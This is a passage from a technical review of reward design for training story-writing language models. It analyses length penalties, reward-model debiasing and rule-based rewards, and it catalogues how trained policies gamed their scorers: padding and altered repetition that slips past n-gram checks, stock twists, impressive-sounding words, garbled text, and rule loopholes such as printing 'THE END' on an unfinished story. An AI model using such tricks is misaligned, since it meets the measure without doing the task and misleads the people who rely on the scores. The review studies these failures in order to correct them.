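One part of the HARPO reward favours padding, because it penalises a text with hallucinations by the unsupported share of its length. Twenty unsupported words reduce the reward by 0.2 in a 100-word summary but by only 0.05 in a 400-word one. The policy gains little from such padding, because a text with any hallucination still loses both the writing reward and the full point for a clean text. The larger obstacle for fiction is that a story written from a one-line prompt has no source document to check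 against.

### When shorter stories scored higher

Rajendhran and colleagues had the opposite problem in POLARIS. Their rubric deducts points for faults such as weak dialogue and structural drift, and a shorter story has fewer sentences in which a judge can find faults. Suppose a 3,000-word story earns 70 points for its merits and loses 40 for faults, while a 1,500-word story for the same prompt earns 62 and loses 15. Dividing the raw scores of 30 and 47 by the rubric's maximum of 108 gives 0.28 for the longer story and 0.44 for the shorter one. The policy could therefore raise its reward by ending its stories early.

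To counter this, the researchers multiply the reward by a factor that depends on the number of words $n$ and the target length:

$$\ell(n) = \max\left(0.15,\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{n_{\mathrm{target}}}}\right)$$

A story half the target length keeps 71% of its reward, and one a quarter of the target length keeps 50%. The penalty is this gentle because training often became unstable when a length penalty dominated the reward. Singhal and colleagues had a similar problem in 2023, when an explicit length penalty stopped the reward from rising on two of their three datasets.

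POLARIS also has a separate length penalty with a tolerance band. For a 3,000-word request, there is no penalty between 2,550 and 3,750 words. Outside the band, the penalty grows in proportion to the relative error, with a weight of 0.8. Developers can set a cap on length, which changes only how the penalty grows above the band. The reward is the quality score minus the penalty, multiplied by the length factor. The table shows the reward without a cap for a story with a constant quality score of 0.5 and no other penalised faults.

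| Words written for a 3,000-word request | Length penalty | Length factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| 1,500 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 2,550 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,750 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 4,500 | 0.16 | 1.22 | 0.42 |
| 6,000 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.03 |

The formula has no upper limit on the length factor, so for a 3,000-word request and equal quality, the reward is highest at 3,750 words, the top of the tolerance band. In principle, this replaces an incentive to write too little with one to write 25% too much. But the trained policy did not overshoot that far. It wrote 109% of the requested length for requests of 1,000–2,000 words, 98% for 2,000–3,000 and 91% for 3,000–4,000. Its stories probably lost enough quality as they got longer to cancel the small bonus.

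The factor also oddly softens the punishment for a short text whose penalties outweigh its quality, because it multiplies negative rewards too. Rajendhran and colleagues didn't train a version without the factor. Since the length penalty alone removes most of the reward from a story half the requested length, it's unclear from their results how much the factor contributed.

Their evaluation shows why quality scores need a length check even outside training. When prompts asked for 8,000–12,000 words, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google, wrote on average 26% of the requested length. It scored 46.5 on the rubric, slightly above the 44.1 of the trained POLARIS model, which wrote 72% of the requested length. The researchers therefore also report an adjusted score, which converts the rubric score to a scale from 0 to 100 and multiplies it by the length ratio, or by its inverse if the story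 is too long. Applied to these averages, the adjustment gives Gemma about 20 and the POLARIS model about 55. It penalizes a story of half the requested length as much as one of double the length, which is simple, but not every reader would mind the two equally.

### A reward for hitting the requested length

Another approach makes length a goal of its own. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of thousands of words. For each prompt, the language model QwQ-32B estimates a suitable range of lengths. If the prompt states a word count, the range is that number plus or minus 10%. For a minimum or maximum, the range extends in only one direction, so "at least 2,000 words" becomes 2,000–2,200 and "no more than 2,000" becomes 1,800–2,000. If the prompt gives no number, QwQ-32B estimates the range from the type of text, such as 800–1,000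 words for a high-school essay or 6,000–10,000 for an academic paper.

The length reward for a text $o$ is then

$$r_{\mathrm{length}}(o) = \begin{cases} 1, & L_{\mathrm{lower}} \le \mathrm{len}(o) \le L_{\mathrm{upper}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mathrm{len}(o)}{L_{\mathrm{lower}}}, & \mathrm{len}(o) < L_{\mathrm{lower}} \\[8pt] \dfrac{L_{\max} - \mathrm{len}(o)}{L_{\max} - L_{\mathrm{upper}}}, & \mathrm{len}(o) > L_{\mathrm{upper}} \end{cases}$$

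For a request of 3,000 words, any text of 2,700 to 3,300 words receives the full reward of 1. Below 2,700 words, the reward falls linearly to 0 for an empty text, so a text of 1,350 words scores $1{,}350 / 2{,}700 = 0.5$. Above 3,300 words, the reward falls linearly to 0 at the maximum length, $L_{\max}$. If $L_{\max}$ is 12,000 words, which is also the highest upper bound that QwQ-32B may set, a text of 7,650 words scores $(12{,}000 - 7{,}650) / (12{,}000 - 3{,}300) = 0.5$.

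The score falls from 1 to 0 over 2,700 words below the band and over 8,700 words above it, so each missing word lowers the score about three times as much as each surplus word. The policy therefore loses half a point for falling 1,350 words short of the band or for exceeding it by 4,350. Wu and colleagues defend strictness about short texts by arguing that a response well short of several thousand words has usually failed the task. But the formula doesn't apply that principle consistently, because the asymmetry changes with the request.

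| Requested words | Band with full reward | Short text scoring 0.5 | Long text scoring 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900–1,100 | 450 | 6,550 |
| 3,000 | 2,700–3,300 | 1,350 | 7,650 |
| 10,000 | 9,000–11,000 | 4,500 | 11,500 |

For a request of 1,000 words, a text more than six times the requested length still gets half the reward. For a request of 10,000 words, each surplus word lowers the reward nine times as much as each missing word. Scaling the maximum length $L_{\max}$ with the request would avoid this. For a 3,000-word request, setting $L_{\max}$ to 6,000 would make surplus and missing words lower the reward equally.

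GRPO reduces the effect of these slopes, because Wu and colleagues rescale the length rewards within each group before they compute the advantages. If every text in a group is too long, the least overlong still get a clearly positive length advantage, however shallow the slope. The asymmetry matters mainly when a group contains both short and long texts. Length makes up only a third of the final advantage, and the rest comes from a reward model for writing quality and a format check. A writing reward that favours long texts can therefore partly offset the length reward.

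Wu and colleagues report that the length reward rose steadily during training. Rajendhran and colleagues later tested the finished model on their own story prompts and got much worse results.

| Requested words | Average length of LongWriter-Zero's stories, relative to the request |
|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 2.55 times |
| 2,000–3,000 | 3.52 times |
| 3,000–4,000 | 2.98 times |
| 4,000–6,000 | 1.88 times |
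| 6,000–8,000 | 1.32 times |
| 8,000–12,000 | 1.03 times |

This is consistent with the reward formula, which is most tolerant of overlong texts when the request is short, but the formula probably isn't the whole cause. If each request is taken as the midpoint of its range, the stories come to roughly 9,000 or 10,000 words for every range above 2,000. The model seems to have written about the same amount whatever the prompt asked for, and Rajendhran and colleagues observed heavy self-repetition in its output. The formula's lenient upper slope may have failed to correct this habit. The prompts and settings used by Rajendhran and colleagues also differed from those in training, so the length control may not have transferred.

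### Correcting the reward model

A length reward counteracts the bias in a writing reward, but removing that bias from the reward model would be more direct. Singhal and colleagues tried this after other ways of restraining length during training, including a stronger KL penalty and rescaled rewards, still produced texts longer than the starting model's. The most encouraging result was on WebGPT, where rescaling the rewards kept answers to 128 tokens instead of 230. The simulated annotators preferred these shorter answers to the standard policy's in 49% of comparisons, so most of the roughly 100 extra tokens had added nothing they valued.

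They then changed the preference data in two ways. Balancing removes pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer text wins as often as the shorter one. Random pairing adds pairs in which a rejected answer to the prompt is preferred to a good answer to a different prompt. This teaches the reward model to check whether a text is relevant to its prompt.

| Dataset and training data | Accuracy of reward model | Correlation with length | Policy's average length (tokens) | Preferred to standard policy |
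|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| WebGPT, balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | – | – |
| WebGPT, random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack, standard | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| Stack, balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack, random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD, standard | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | – |
| RLCD, balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD, random pairing | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

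Balancing worked well on Stack, where the policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model had and the annotators preferred them to the standard policy's. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, so the researchers didn't train a policy on it. Either the original model had learned little besides length, or too few pairs remained for the balanced one to learn anything else. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

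Random pairing preserved accuracy and weakened the correlation with length on all three datasets. Yet the Stack policy wrote answers just as long as before, and the RLCD policy wrote longer ones. So a lower correlation on a sample of texts doesn't guarantee that a policy will stop using length to gain reward. Even a weak preference for length can lead a policy to write longer answers if length is the easiest thing for it to change.

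Later methods try to separate length from quality without throwing data away. ODIN, a reward model design from 2024, has two outputs, one for quality and one for length:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + r_L(x,y)$$

Training fits the sum of the length output $r_L$ and the quality output $r_Q$ to the human preferences. It also pushes $r_L$ to follow the length of the text and $r_Q$ to have no correlation with it. The length output captures the part of the preferences that length can explain, so the quality output doesn't need to learn it. Developers then discard $r_L$ and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

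A quality score can be biased by length even when its overall correlation with length is zero. For example, the score may be low for very short texts, high for medium-length ones and low again for very long ones, so a policy that writes short texts could raise its reward by lengthening them. Bias fitting is a way to correct for such curves. Developers train an ordinary reward model, then fit a second, smaller model that predicts the reward from length alone, and use the fitted curve to correct the scores.

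Suppose a reward model's average score is 1.0 for 500-word stories and 2.3 for 3,000-word stories. A 500-word story that scores 1.8 is 0.8 above the average for its length, and a 3,000-word story that scores 2.8 is 0.5 above. The longer story gets the higher reward without the length correction and the lower reward with it.

That is an improvement only if the curve measures bias. In the notation of Wang, Hao and colleagues, the judge's score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise. If the noise averages out, the average score at a given length $\ell$ is

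$$\mathbb{E}[J \mid \ell] = \mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{true}} \mid \ell] + \mathbb{E}[B \mid \ell]$$

The fitted curve estimates the whole relationship between length and reward, but the correction should remove only the part due to length bias. If the longer stories in the sample really are better, perhaps because more committed writers wrote them, subtracting the curve also removes some of their true quality. ODIN has the same weakness, because quality that correlates with length can end up in the output that developers discard.

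Specially constructed pairs can help a reward model separate the effect of length from that of content. Some pairs contain the same story at two lengths, for example an original of 1,200 words and a version padded to 2,000 words with no new events. Others contain two stories of equal length, one of which has a worse ending. The padded pairs train the reward model not to reward extra words alone, while the equal-length pairs train it on preferences that length can't explain. Balancing ordinary pairs can't do this, since the longer text usually differs in content as well. However, if a language model writes all the padding, the reward model may learn to penalise that model's recognisable style and still reward other kinds of padding.

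### When the prompt calls for a long text

Even if a scorer separated length from content perfectly, training could still favour stories that are too short. If a prompt asks for a 3,000-word story and the policy writes one complete story of that length and one polished 600-word sketch, a scorer that gives no credit for length may rate them equally. Training would then probably push the policy towards sketches, because long stories are harder to write well. Before training, Rajendhran and colleagues' model scored 40.9 on their rubric for requests of 1,000–2,000 words and −11.8 for requests of 8,000–12,000. A policy with that profile would gain a lot of reward by stopping early, unless the reward function penalised missing words.

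The correction therefore has to depend on the prompt. Adaptive methods can remove most of the credit for length when a user wants a limerick or a brief answer, and little or none when the user wants a novella. This requires a reliable way to tell how long each response should be. A stated word count makes that clear, but "write a story about my grandmother" could reasonably produce 500 words or 5,000. A person or model then has to choose a length, as QwQ-32B does for LongWriter-Zero, and the policy will learn that choice whether or not it suits the story.

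A simpler approach is to remove the credit for length from the writing reward and use a separate rule to compare the word count with the request. When texts grow or shrink, developers can then see whether the reward or the rule is responsible, and they can adjust the rule without retraining the reward model. However, the rule can only check the number of words. Wu and colleagues found that their policy sometimes reached the required length by repeating passages with small changes.

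## Repeated plots, phrases and formats that raise the score

A length rule checks only how many words a policy writes, not their content. In their second run, which used the LitBench reward model, Baldo and colleagues collected 15 patterns from stories that scored well, such as villains who repent after one short speech and endings that continue for paragraphs after the plot has finished. Every five steps, a language model, GLM 5.2, looked for such patterns, and a judge then penalised them. The patterns fall roughly into five groups.

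| Group | Pattern | First recorded (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Extra scenes and episodes that the story's idea doesn't need | 25, again at 45 |
| Padding | A series of confrontations that repeat the same point | 30 |
| Padding | A sentimental epilogue that restates the themes | 50 |
| Padding | Revelations stacked on top of one another | 180 |
| Plot | Stakes that grow to a cosmic scale | 40 |
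| Plot | An opponent who changes sides within one scene | 95 |
| Plot | A hero whose movement transforms society | 100 |
| Plot | A twist that turns a guilty act into secret heroism | 135 |
| False depth | Dialogue that sounds profound but goes in circles | 10 |
| False depth | Characters who deliver philosophical lectures | 55 |
| False depth | A whole world that serves as a metaphor for one emotion | 85 |
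| Form | A line from the prompt that returns as a refrain | 90 |
| Form | System logs, ledgers and classified files inside the story | 175 |
| Breakdown | Garbled words and stray foreign characters | 15 |
| Breakdown | A character whose name changes partway through | 110 |

Each pattern may have started well before its recorded step. GLM 5.2 read only 32 of the 512 stories from a step, and it had to find a pattern under at least two prompts. If one story in a hundred had the pattern, a sample of 32 would include two or more such stories only about 4% of the time.

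The penalties also affected the order. By step 95, when the repentant villain entered the list, GLM 5.2 had already recorded nine other patterns for the judge to penalise. The policy may have turned to repentant villains because its earlier tricks no longer raised its score. Or GLM 5.2 may have recorded them late because it could add only one pattern per round. Most of the plot devices appear later than most of the padding, which would fit the finding by Wang, Hao and colleagues that features that are hard for a model to produce spread more slowly, though the dates aren't enough to confirm this.

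### Padding, plot devices and false depth

The padding patterns are easy to produce because they need few new ideas. A sentimental epilogue repeats the themes of a story that has already ended, then closes on a poetic line. In a chain of revelations, each explanation prompts a question, which prompts another explanation. The first length entry covered stories of well over 2,000 words with added scenes and epilogues. It lapsed when the sampled stories stopped showing the pattern, but GLM 5.2 added it again at step 45 for stories of more than 2,500 words.

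The plot devices supply the payoff of a good story without the scenes that should lead up to it. In one story, a sheep turns out to be a "world anchor" that prevents the destruction of a continent. In stories about guilt, someone arrives to explain that the hero's harmful act secretly saved many more lives. Reddit voters may well have liked such moments, since Fein and colleagues found many unexpected twists in the preferred stories in LitBench. But writers usually prepare for a good twist earlier in the story. A reward model trained on their stories got little signal for separating the twist from the preparation, so a policy may be able to earn the reward with the twist alone.

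False depth imitates serious fiction in a similar way. In the earliest pattern on the list, characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict one another, such as a plea to die and the reply that the speaker is already dead. In later stories, gods lectured on the nature of destruction, or societies were organised around toothpaste or bridge engineering to teach a single lesson about pain or connection. The patterns of form are more mechanical. Repeating a line from the prompt may raise the score because it makes the story look relevant, regardless of what happens between the repetitions.

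None of these devices is always a fault. *Dracula* consists largely of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings, and characters in *The Brothers Karamazov* lecture one another for pages. GLM 5.2 judged what counted as a flaw. Its instructions listed inflated length and formulaic openings and endings as typical examples, which made it more likely to find padding.

The list is also weak evidence about causes. GLM 5.2 found patterns in stories with above-average scores, but those stories may have scored well for other reasons. A more direct test would be to cut the epilogue from a story and score the story again.

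### Garbled text in high-scoring stories

By step 15, some stories with above-average scores contained Chinese characters and broken words in the middle of English sentences. It is hard to see why a reward model would prefer such text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in some stories by a Qwen3-4B model trained with a judge and a fixed rubric. One story begins in fluent prose about a woman who reports on small-town oddities, but a string of symbols replaces the name of her newspaper.

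This may be closer to damage that the scorer fails to penalize than to reward hacking, as Motwani and colleagues describe it. Reddit posts in English rarely contain stray Chinese characters, so a reward model trained on those posts has had little chance to learn to penalize the characters. A judge with a rubric may also deduct nothing for one broken phrase in an otherwise readable story. If the rest of the story scores well, the update reinforces the broken words along with everything else. The same process might explain how Jia and colleagues' policy began producing complete gibberish, though in that case the reward model kept giving high scores when there was no good story left.

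Character names that change partway through a story could have a similar explanation. In one story, a cereal mascot is first called Toby and later the Tiger. This looks like an ordinary error in a long text, and it could survive training because the reward model doesn't penalize inconsistent names.

### Stock openings and impressive words

While training LongWriter-Zero, Wu and colleagues noticed that the policy sometimes used stock openings such as "Early morning", which reliably earned good scores from the writing reward model. The reward model also scored text with sophisticated-sounding terms slightly higher, and the policy inserted such terms where the meaning didn't call for them, which made the text sound more expert without adding content. Wu and colleagues give no counts, so these habits could have affected a few texts or a large share of them.

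Impressive vocabulary may also raise benchmark scores. Wu and colleagues suspect that the small model that scores WritingBench responses is vulnerable to tricks with words and sentences. LongWriter-Zero scored highest on WritingBench among the models they compared, but it beat the runner-up by only 8.69 to 8.68, a difference that a few well-chosen keywords could explain.

### When one device takes over

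Most of the patterns above would do little harm if they appeared only now and then, but without penalties they can spread to most of what a policy writes. Baldo and colleagues took the patterns that GLM 5.2 had found in the penalised runs and looked for them in the policies trained on reward models alone. In their counselling task, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns listed for that task, and the average reply showed more than four. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

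In creative writing, the word "galactic" spread to almost every story as the stories collapsed to a single theme. A small but consistent bonus can cause such a collapse. Suppose stories set in space score slightly higher than the rest of their group under most prompts. Most groups then push the policy towards space, while a detail that suits a story about a family kitchen is reinforced only under the few prompts about kitchens.

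The reward model probably did little to keep the stories on topic. Both stories in every LitBench pair answered the same prompt, so stories in its training data rarely lost because they ignored the prompt. Singhal and colleagues randomly pair good answers with prompts they don't belong to, which would give a reward model some examples of answers that lose because they are off topic.

Motwani and colleagues used entropy to measure a less extreme form of narrowing. Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same ones. Training with the fixed rubric reduced entropy to 73% of its starting value. The drop indicates that the policy had fewer ways of continuing its stories, but entropy doesn't measure what the stories have in common.

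### Why a scorer of single stories can't notice

A reward model can judge every story correctly on its own and still lead a policy to overuse a device. Suppose that a twist ending is worth 0.3 points to a reader who hasn't met one lately, and less to a reader who has met many. If a share $p$ of all stories end in a twist, let each twist be worth $0.3 - 0.5p$. The average benefit per story, counting those without a twist as zero, is then

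$$V(p) = p\,(0.3 - 0.5p)$$

Now suppose that one story in ten had a twist in the data that trained the reward model. At that share a twist is worth 0.25 points, and the reward model learns this value. It adds 0.25 to the score of every story with a twist, so the average gain in reward is

$$R(p) = 0.25\,p$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how the two quantities separate.

| Share of stories with a twist | Average gain in reward | Average benefit to readers |
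|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0.075 | 0.045 |
| 60% | 0.150 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.250 | −0.200 |

Readers benefit most when 30% of stories have a twist, but the reward keeps rising until every story has one. The reward model scores each story using only the prompt and the story itself, so the score can't reflect the share of stories that have a twist. Collecting more preference pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the reward model already ranks those pairs correctly.

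GRPO compares 16 stories for the same prompt in this run, but this doesn't prevent repetition, because the reward model scores each story separately. Once all 16 end in a twist, they all get the same 0.25 bonus, which cancels out when the group's average score is subtracted. The policy then gets no further push towards or away from twists. If one story ends without a twist, it misses the bonus and, other things being equal, gets a negative advantage, so a device that has taken over tends to stay.

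The judge that applied the penalties in Baldo and colleagues' second run also received one text at a time, so GLM 5.2 was instructed to describe only flaws that a judge could recognise in a single text. The list therefore could not include "too many stories are about the galaxy", even though this was obvious to anyone who read 50 of them. The closest entry is cosmic stakes, which a judge can find in one story.

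Giving a scorer more text may not be enough either. In another counselling experiment, the policy wrote several replies in each conversation, and the reward model was given the earlier ones. The policy still learned to ask several questions in one reply and to offer options within a question. The reward model's input didn't include replies from other conversations, so it couldn't compare across them.

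### Patterns in the reasoning

Many current models plan in a reasoning trace before they answer. In Baldo and colleagues' creative-writing run, the reward model scored only the story, but the reasoning changed too. When the reward model was the only source of reward, the share of traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

A model's reasoning can pick up rewarded patterns because it shapes the story and therefore affects the score. When a user asked LongWriter-Zero for a ghost story, for example, its reasoning included the idea of describing the house as a living creature. In the finished story, the house "felt like a lung holding its breath". GRPO normally gives the reasoning tokens the same advantage as the story tokens, so a high score makes both the reasoning and the story more likely.

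The forum's name may have spread because it helps the policy score well. The reward model learned from votes on that forum, so a plan that mentions it may lead to the kind of story its voters liked. Or the name may have no effect, and have spread because it happened to appear in the plans of some high-scoring stories early on. Researchers could test this by deleting the name from a set of traces and having the policy write the stories again. If the name helps, the scores should fall. The first explanation is perhaps more likely, though this is a guess, because an increase to 59% seems large for a phrase that has no effect.

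Developers read reasoning traces to understand what a model is doing, and Baldo and colleagues warn that collapsed reasoning may make this harder. In this case, however, the traces showed that the policy had come to associate the task with a particular audience, which would have been hard to tell from the stories.

### Habits from before the training run

The creative-writing run started from a released model that had already been post-trained, so some of the model's habits probably predate the run. Researchers need to measure the starting model too, to separate these habits from those the reward creates or amplifies. The first three rows of the table come from Baldo and colleagues' training on reward models alone, and the last row comes from Motwani and colleagues' training with a fixed rubric.

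| Habit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces that name r/WritingPrompts | 1% | 59% |
| Counselling replies that begin with "Okay" | Almost none | About 60% |
| Listed patterns per counselling reply | About 1.5 | More than 4 |
| N-gram repetition score for Qwen3-4B | 11.51 | 13.58 |

Training produced nearly all of the first two habits. The n-gram score, which measures how much a model reuses the same short sequences of words, rose by only 18%. Most of that repetition was there before training, so someone who looked only at the trained model could wrongly blame the reward for it. The starting model already showed about a third of the final number of counselling patterns, and training added the rest.

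A habit in the starting model can come from an earlier reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and traces the habit largely to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality option. That option accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response elsewhere.

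OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with these words. Comparing answers to the same task gives better evidence than listing patterns in high-scoring texts. It still doesn't prove that the words themselves earned the reward, since answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too.

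The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The habit could then spread to later models, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in such data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy option yet used these words more than its predecessor. If someone trained GPT-5.5 to write stories, the goblins would be there from the first step, so the reward used in that training would not have caused them.

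LongWriter-Zero is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues gave its base model additional pretraining before they applied any reward. About 1% of that data was reasoning by an earlier model that they had trained with the same kind of reward. They kept this share small so that the new model wouldn't memorise particular patterns. Another 40% was Chinese novels. An opening like "Early morning" could have come from the novels and become more common because the reward model scored it highly.

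Further training can also reduce repetition already present in the starting model. When Motwani and colleagues replaced the fixed rubric with pairwise comparisons and added new criteria as training went on, the repetition score fell to 7.52, well below the starting model's.

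## Format, repetition and constraint rules in the reward

A learned scorer may give high marks to a story that stops in the middle of a scene or prints the same paragraph twice. Developers therefore add rules that check for such faults directly. A rule can test whether the output has the required parts, ends with a required line, repeats sentences, or follows the prompt's instructions. Simple rules take little compute and give the same result every time. But they test only the form of a text, so a policy can often satisfy them without achieving their purpose.

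### What structural rules check

LongWriter-Zero's format reward has two parts. The first requires the output to be exactly one thinking section followed by one answer section, each between its own markers, which keeps the planning separate from the finished text. The second penalises repetitive answers. The length reward makes this penalty necessary, since a policy can easily reach several thousand words by printing nearly identical paragraphs. Wu and colleagues don't give a formula for the penalty, so it is unclear how much a given amount of repetition lowers the reward.

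The required structure slowed training at first. When Wu and colleagues instructed the model to plan before writing, its writing scores started near zero, which they attribute to the model having to learn the two-part format. The planning model later overtook a version that wrote its answer directly.

The project on authorial style uses a rule to encourage complete stories. Its prompts ask for 1,200 to 1,500 words and a final line that reads "THE END". In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, the completeness reward is zero without that line. With it, the reward depends on the number of words $w$:

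$$\ell(w) = \begin{cases} 0, & w < 500 \\[2pt] w/1200, & 500 \le w < 1200 \\[2pt] 1, & 1200 \le w \le 1600 \\[2pt] 1-\sqrt{\dfrac{w-1600}{1500}}, & w > 1600 \end{cases}$$

Because of the square root, the first words over the limit reduce this reward more than later ones do. A story of 1,700 words, 100 over the limit, loses 26% of the reward. Stories of 600 and 1,975 words each lose half.

The final line is meant to show that the story is finished, but a policy could break off in the middle of an argument, print "THE END" and receive full marks for completeness. A story with a proper ending but no such line would get zero. The rule also has little influence on the total reward, which is 60% style, 30% content and 10% completeness. Leaving out the line lowers the total by at most 0.1 points, which a style score 0.17 higher would offset.

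Perhaps few stories broke the rule, because the researchers had trained the model before reinforcement learning on example stories of the right length that ended with the required line. If nearly every story in a group passes, the completeness reward barely affects the advantages.

### How altered repetition gets through

Wu and colleagues penalised overlap between sentences and between short sequences of words, but the policy still sometimes padded its texts with slightly altered repeats. For example, a story might contain "The rain fell softly on the old tin roof" in one paragraph and "Rain was falling gently on the ancient tin roof" in another. A check for shared three-word sequences would find none, whereas an exact copy of the first sentence would match all seven.

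A check that compares meanings instead of words could catch this pair, but it might also penalise a refrain, a character's catchphrase or a scene that two witnesses describe in turn. Loosening the threshold to allow deliberate repetition also lets padding through. Wherever developers set the threshold, a policy that needs more words to gain reward can repeat itself just below it.

Wu and colleagues added a multi-stage detector to catch repeated patterns as well as repeated wording. They say their countermeasures substantially reduced the most common exploits without eliminating them, but give no counts. Rajendhran and colleagues later found heavy self-repetition in the finished model, which suggests that much of it got past the countermeasures, at least on their prompts.

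To measure what each rule contributes, researchers would have to train the same model several times, leaving out a different rule each time. Wu and colleagues instead tested versions without the thinking step and without the additional pretraining, using all three rewards throughout. The authorial-style project varied only the strength of the KL penalty. So neither project shows whether its structural rules improved the writing, or even whether the repetition penalty reduced repetition.

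### Combining rules with a quality score

Developers also have to decide how much a broken rule should count against good writing. If they simply add the rewards together, whichever has the largest numerical range can dominate. Wu and colleagues avoid this by normalising each reward within its group before they compute an advantage from it. They then average the three advantages:

$$A_{\mathrm{final}} = \frac{1}{3}\left(A_{\mathrm{length}} + A_{\mathrm{write}} + A_{\mathrm{format}}\right)$$

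This puts the rewards on a comparable scale, but high quality can still outweigh a broken rule. In an invented group of four stories, three break a format rule. All four are the same length, so their length advantage is zero.

| Story | Quality score | Follows the rule | Quality advantage | Format advantage | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Yes | −1.00 | +1.73 | +0.24 |
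| B | 6 | No | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.30 |
| C | 6 | No | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.30 |
| D | 9 | No | +1.67 | −0.58 | +0.36 |

The update encourages story D the most, even though the story breaks the rule. Its format advantage is only −0.58 because most of the group breaks the rule too. If only D had broken it, its format advantage would have been −1.73, just enough to cancel its lead in quality. Averaging therefore penalizes a violation least when the violation is common.

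Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to fixed weights for this reason in *RLMR*, a project led by Tencent's Hunyuan team. Their example is a prompt for an advertising slogan that must start with the letter X and have at most 15 words. One slogan has 13 words, starts with "Xtreme" and gets 8.9 from the writing reward model. Another has 16 words, starts with "eXperience" and gets 9.0. A policy trained on quality alone would learn to prefer the second slogan, even though it breaks both rules. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Mixed Rewards (RLMR), lowers that slogan's score to 3.5.

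RLMR's writing reward model was trained on 200,000 human comparisons. A general language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks the constraints by turning the prompt's requirements into a checklist and passing a text only if the text meets every item. This check is more flexible than a fixed rule, but language models can miscount words.

RLMR deducts the same penalty $\delta$ from every text in the group that fails the check, and recalculates the penalty for each group so that all the failures end up below the average. Suppose a group has $n$ texts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and $k$ of them break a constraint. After the deduction, the average is

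$$\bar r' = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i - k\delta\right)$$

Each offending text should finish at least a margin $\gamma$ below this average. The hardest one to push down is the one with the highest original reward, $r^{\mathrm{vio}}_{\max}$. If it is low enough, so are the others:

$$r^{\mathrm{vio}}_{\max} - \delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i - k\delta\right) - \gamma$$

Multiplying by $n$ and moving the terms with $\delta$ to one side gives

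$$(n-k)\,\delta \;\ge\; n\,r^{\mathrm{vio}}_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

so, provided that at least one text passes the check,

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{n\,r^{\mathrm{vio}}_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{n-k}$$

The divisor is $n-k$ because the penalty also lowers the average. Each point of penalty lowers an offending text's score by one point and the average by $k/n$ of a point, so the penalty has to be larger when more texts break the constraint.

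In Liao and colleagues' own example, three texts have rewards of 8, 8 and 3, which add up to 19. One of the texts with 8 points breaks a constraint, and the margin is 1:

$$\delta = \frac{3 \times 8 + 3 \times 1 - 19}{3-1} = \frac{8}{2} = 4$$

The offending text's score drops from 8 to 4, which lowers the average from 6.33 to 5 and leaves the text one point below average. The other text that scored 8 is three points above average. The text that scored 3 obeyed every constraint but is two points below average, so the update discourages it more than the better-written text that broke a constraint.

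When only one text in a group passes the check, RLMR rewards that text however badly it is written. The four invented stories show this side effect. With a margin of 0.5, which Liao and colleagues generally used in training, the penalty is 12. The scores become 5, −6, −6 and −3, and the advantages become +1.67, −0.78, −0.78 and −0.11. Story D no longer benefits from breaking the rule, but story A, the worst written of the four, is now the only one with a positive advantage.

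If every text breaks a constraint, then $k = n$ and the divisor is zero. No penalty can work here, because deducting the same amount from every text leaves the differences between them unchanged. The best-written text would still score above average, and GRPO would reinforce it. Liao and colleagues therefore drop these groups and draw new prompts. They also drop groups whose rewards are all very high or all very low.

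As a result, the policy learns nothing from prompts whose constraints it can't yet meet, and there may be many such prompts. Suppose a prompt has ten constraints, and the policy meets each one 80% of the time, independently. Only 11% of its texts would meet all ten, and about 40% of groups of eight texts would contain no such text. Scoring the share of constraints that a text meets would still provide some signal in these groups. Liao and colleagues reject this because they consider partial compliance equivalent to complete failure in creative writing.

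Their own case study suggests otherwise. A doctor's reply to a patient's letter had to open and close with prescribed sentences. The policy trained on quality alone left out the opening sentence, and its reply scored 3 points. The policy trained with fixed weights included both sentences but wrote formulaic text between them, and its reply scored 2.

### How RLMR compares with simpler rewards

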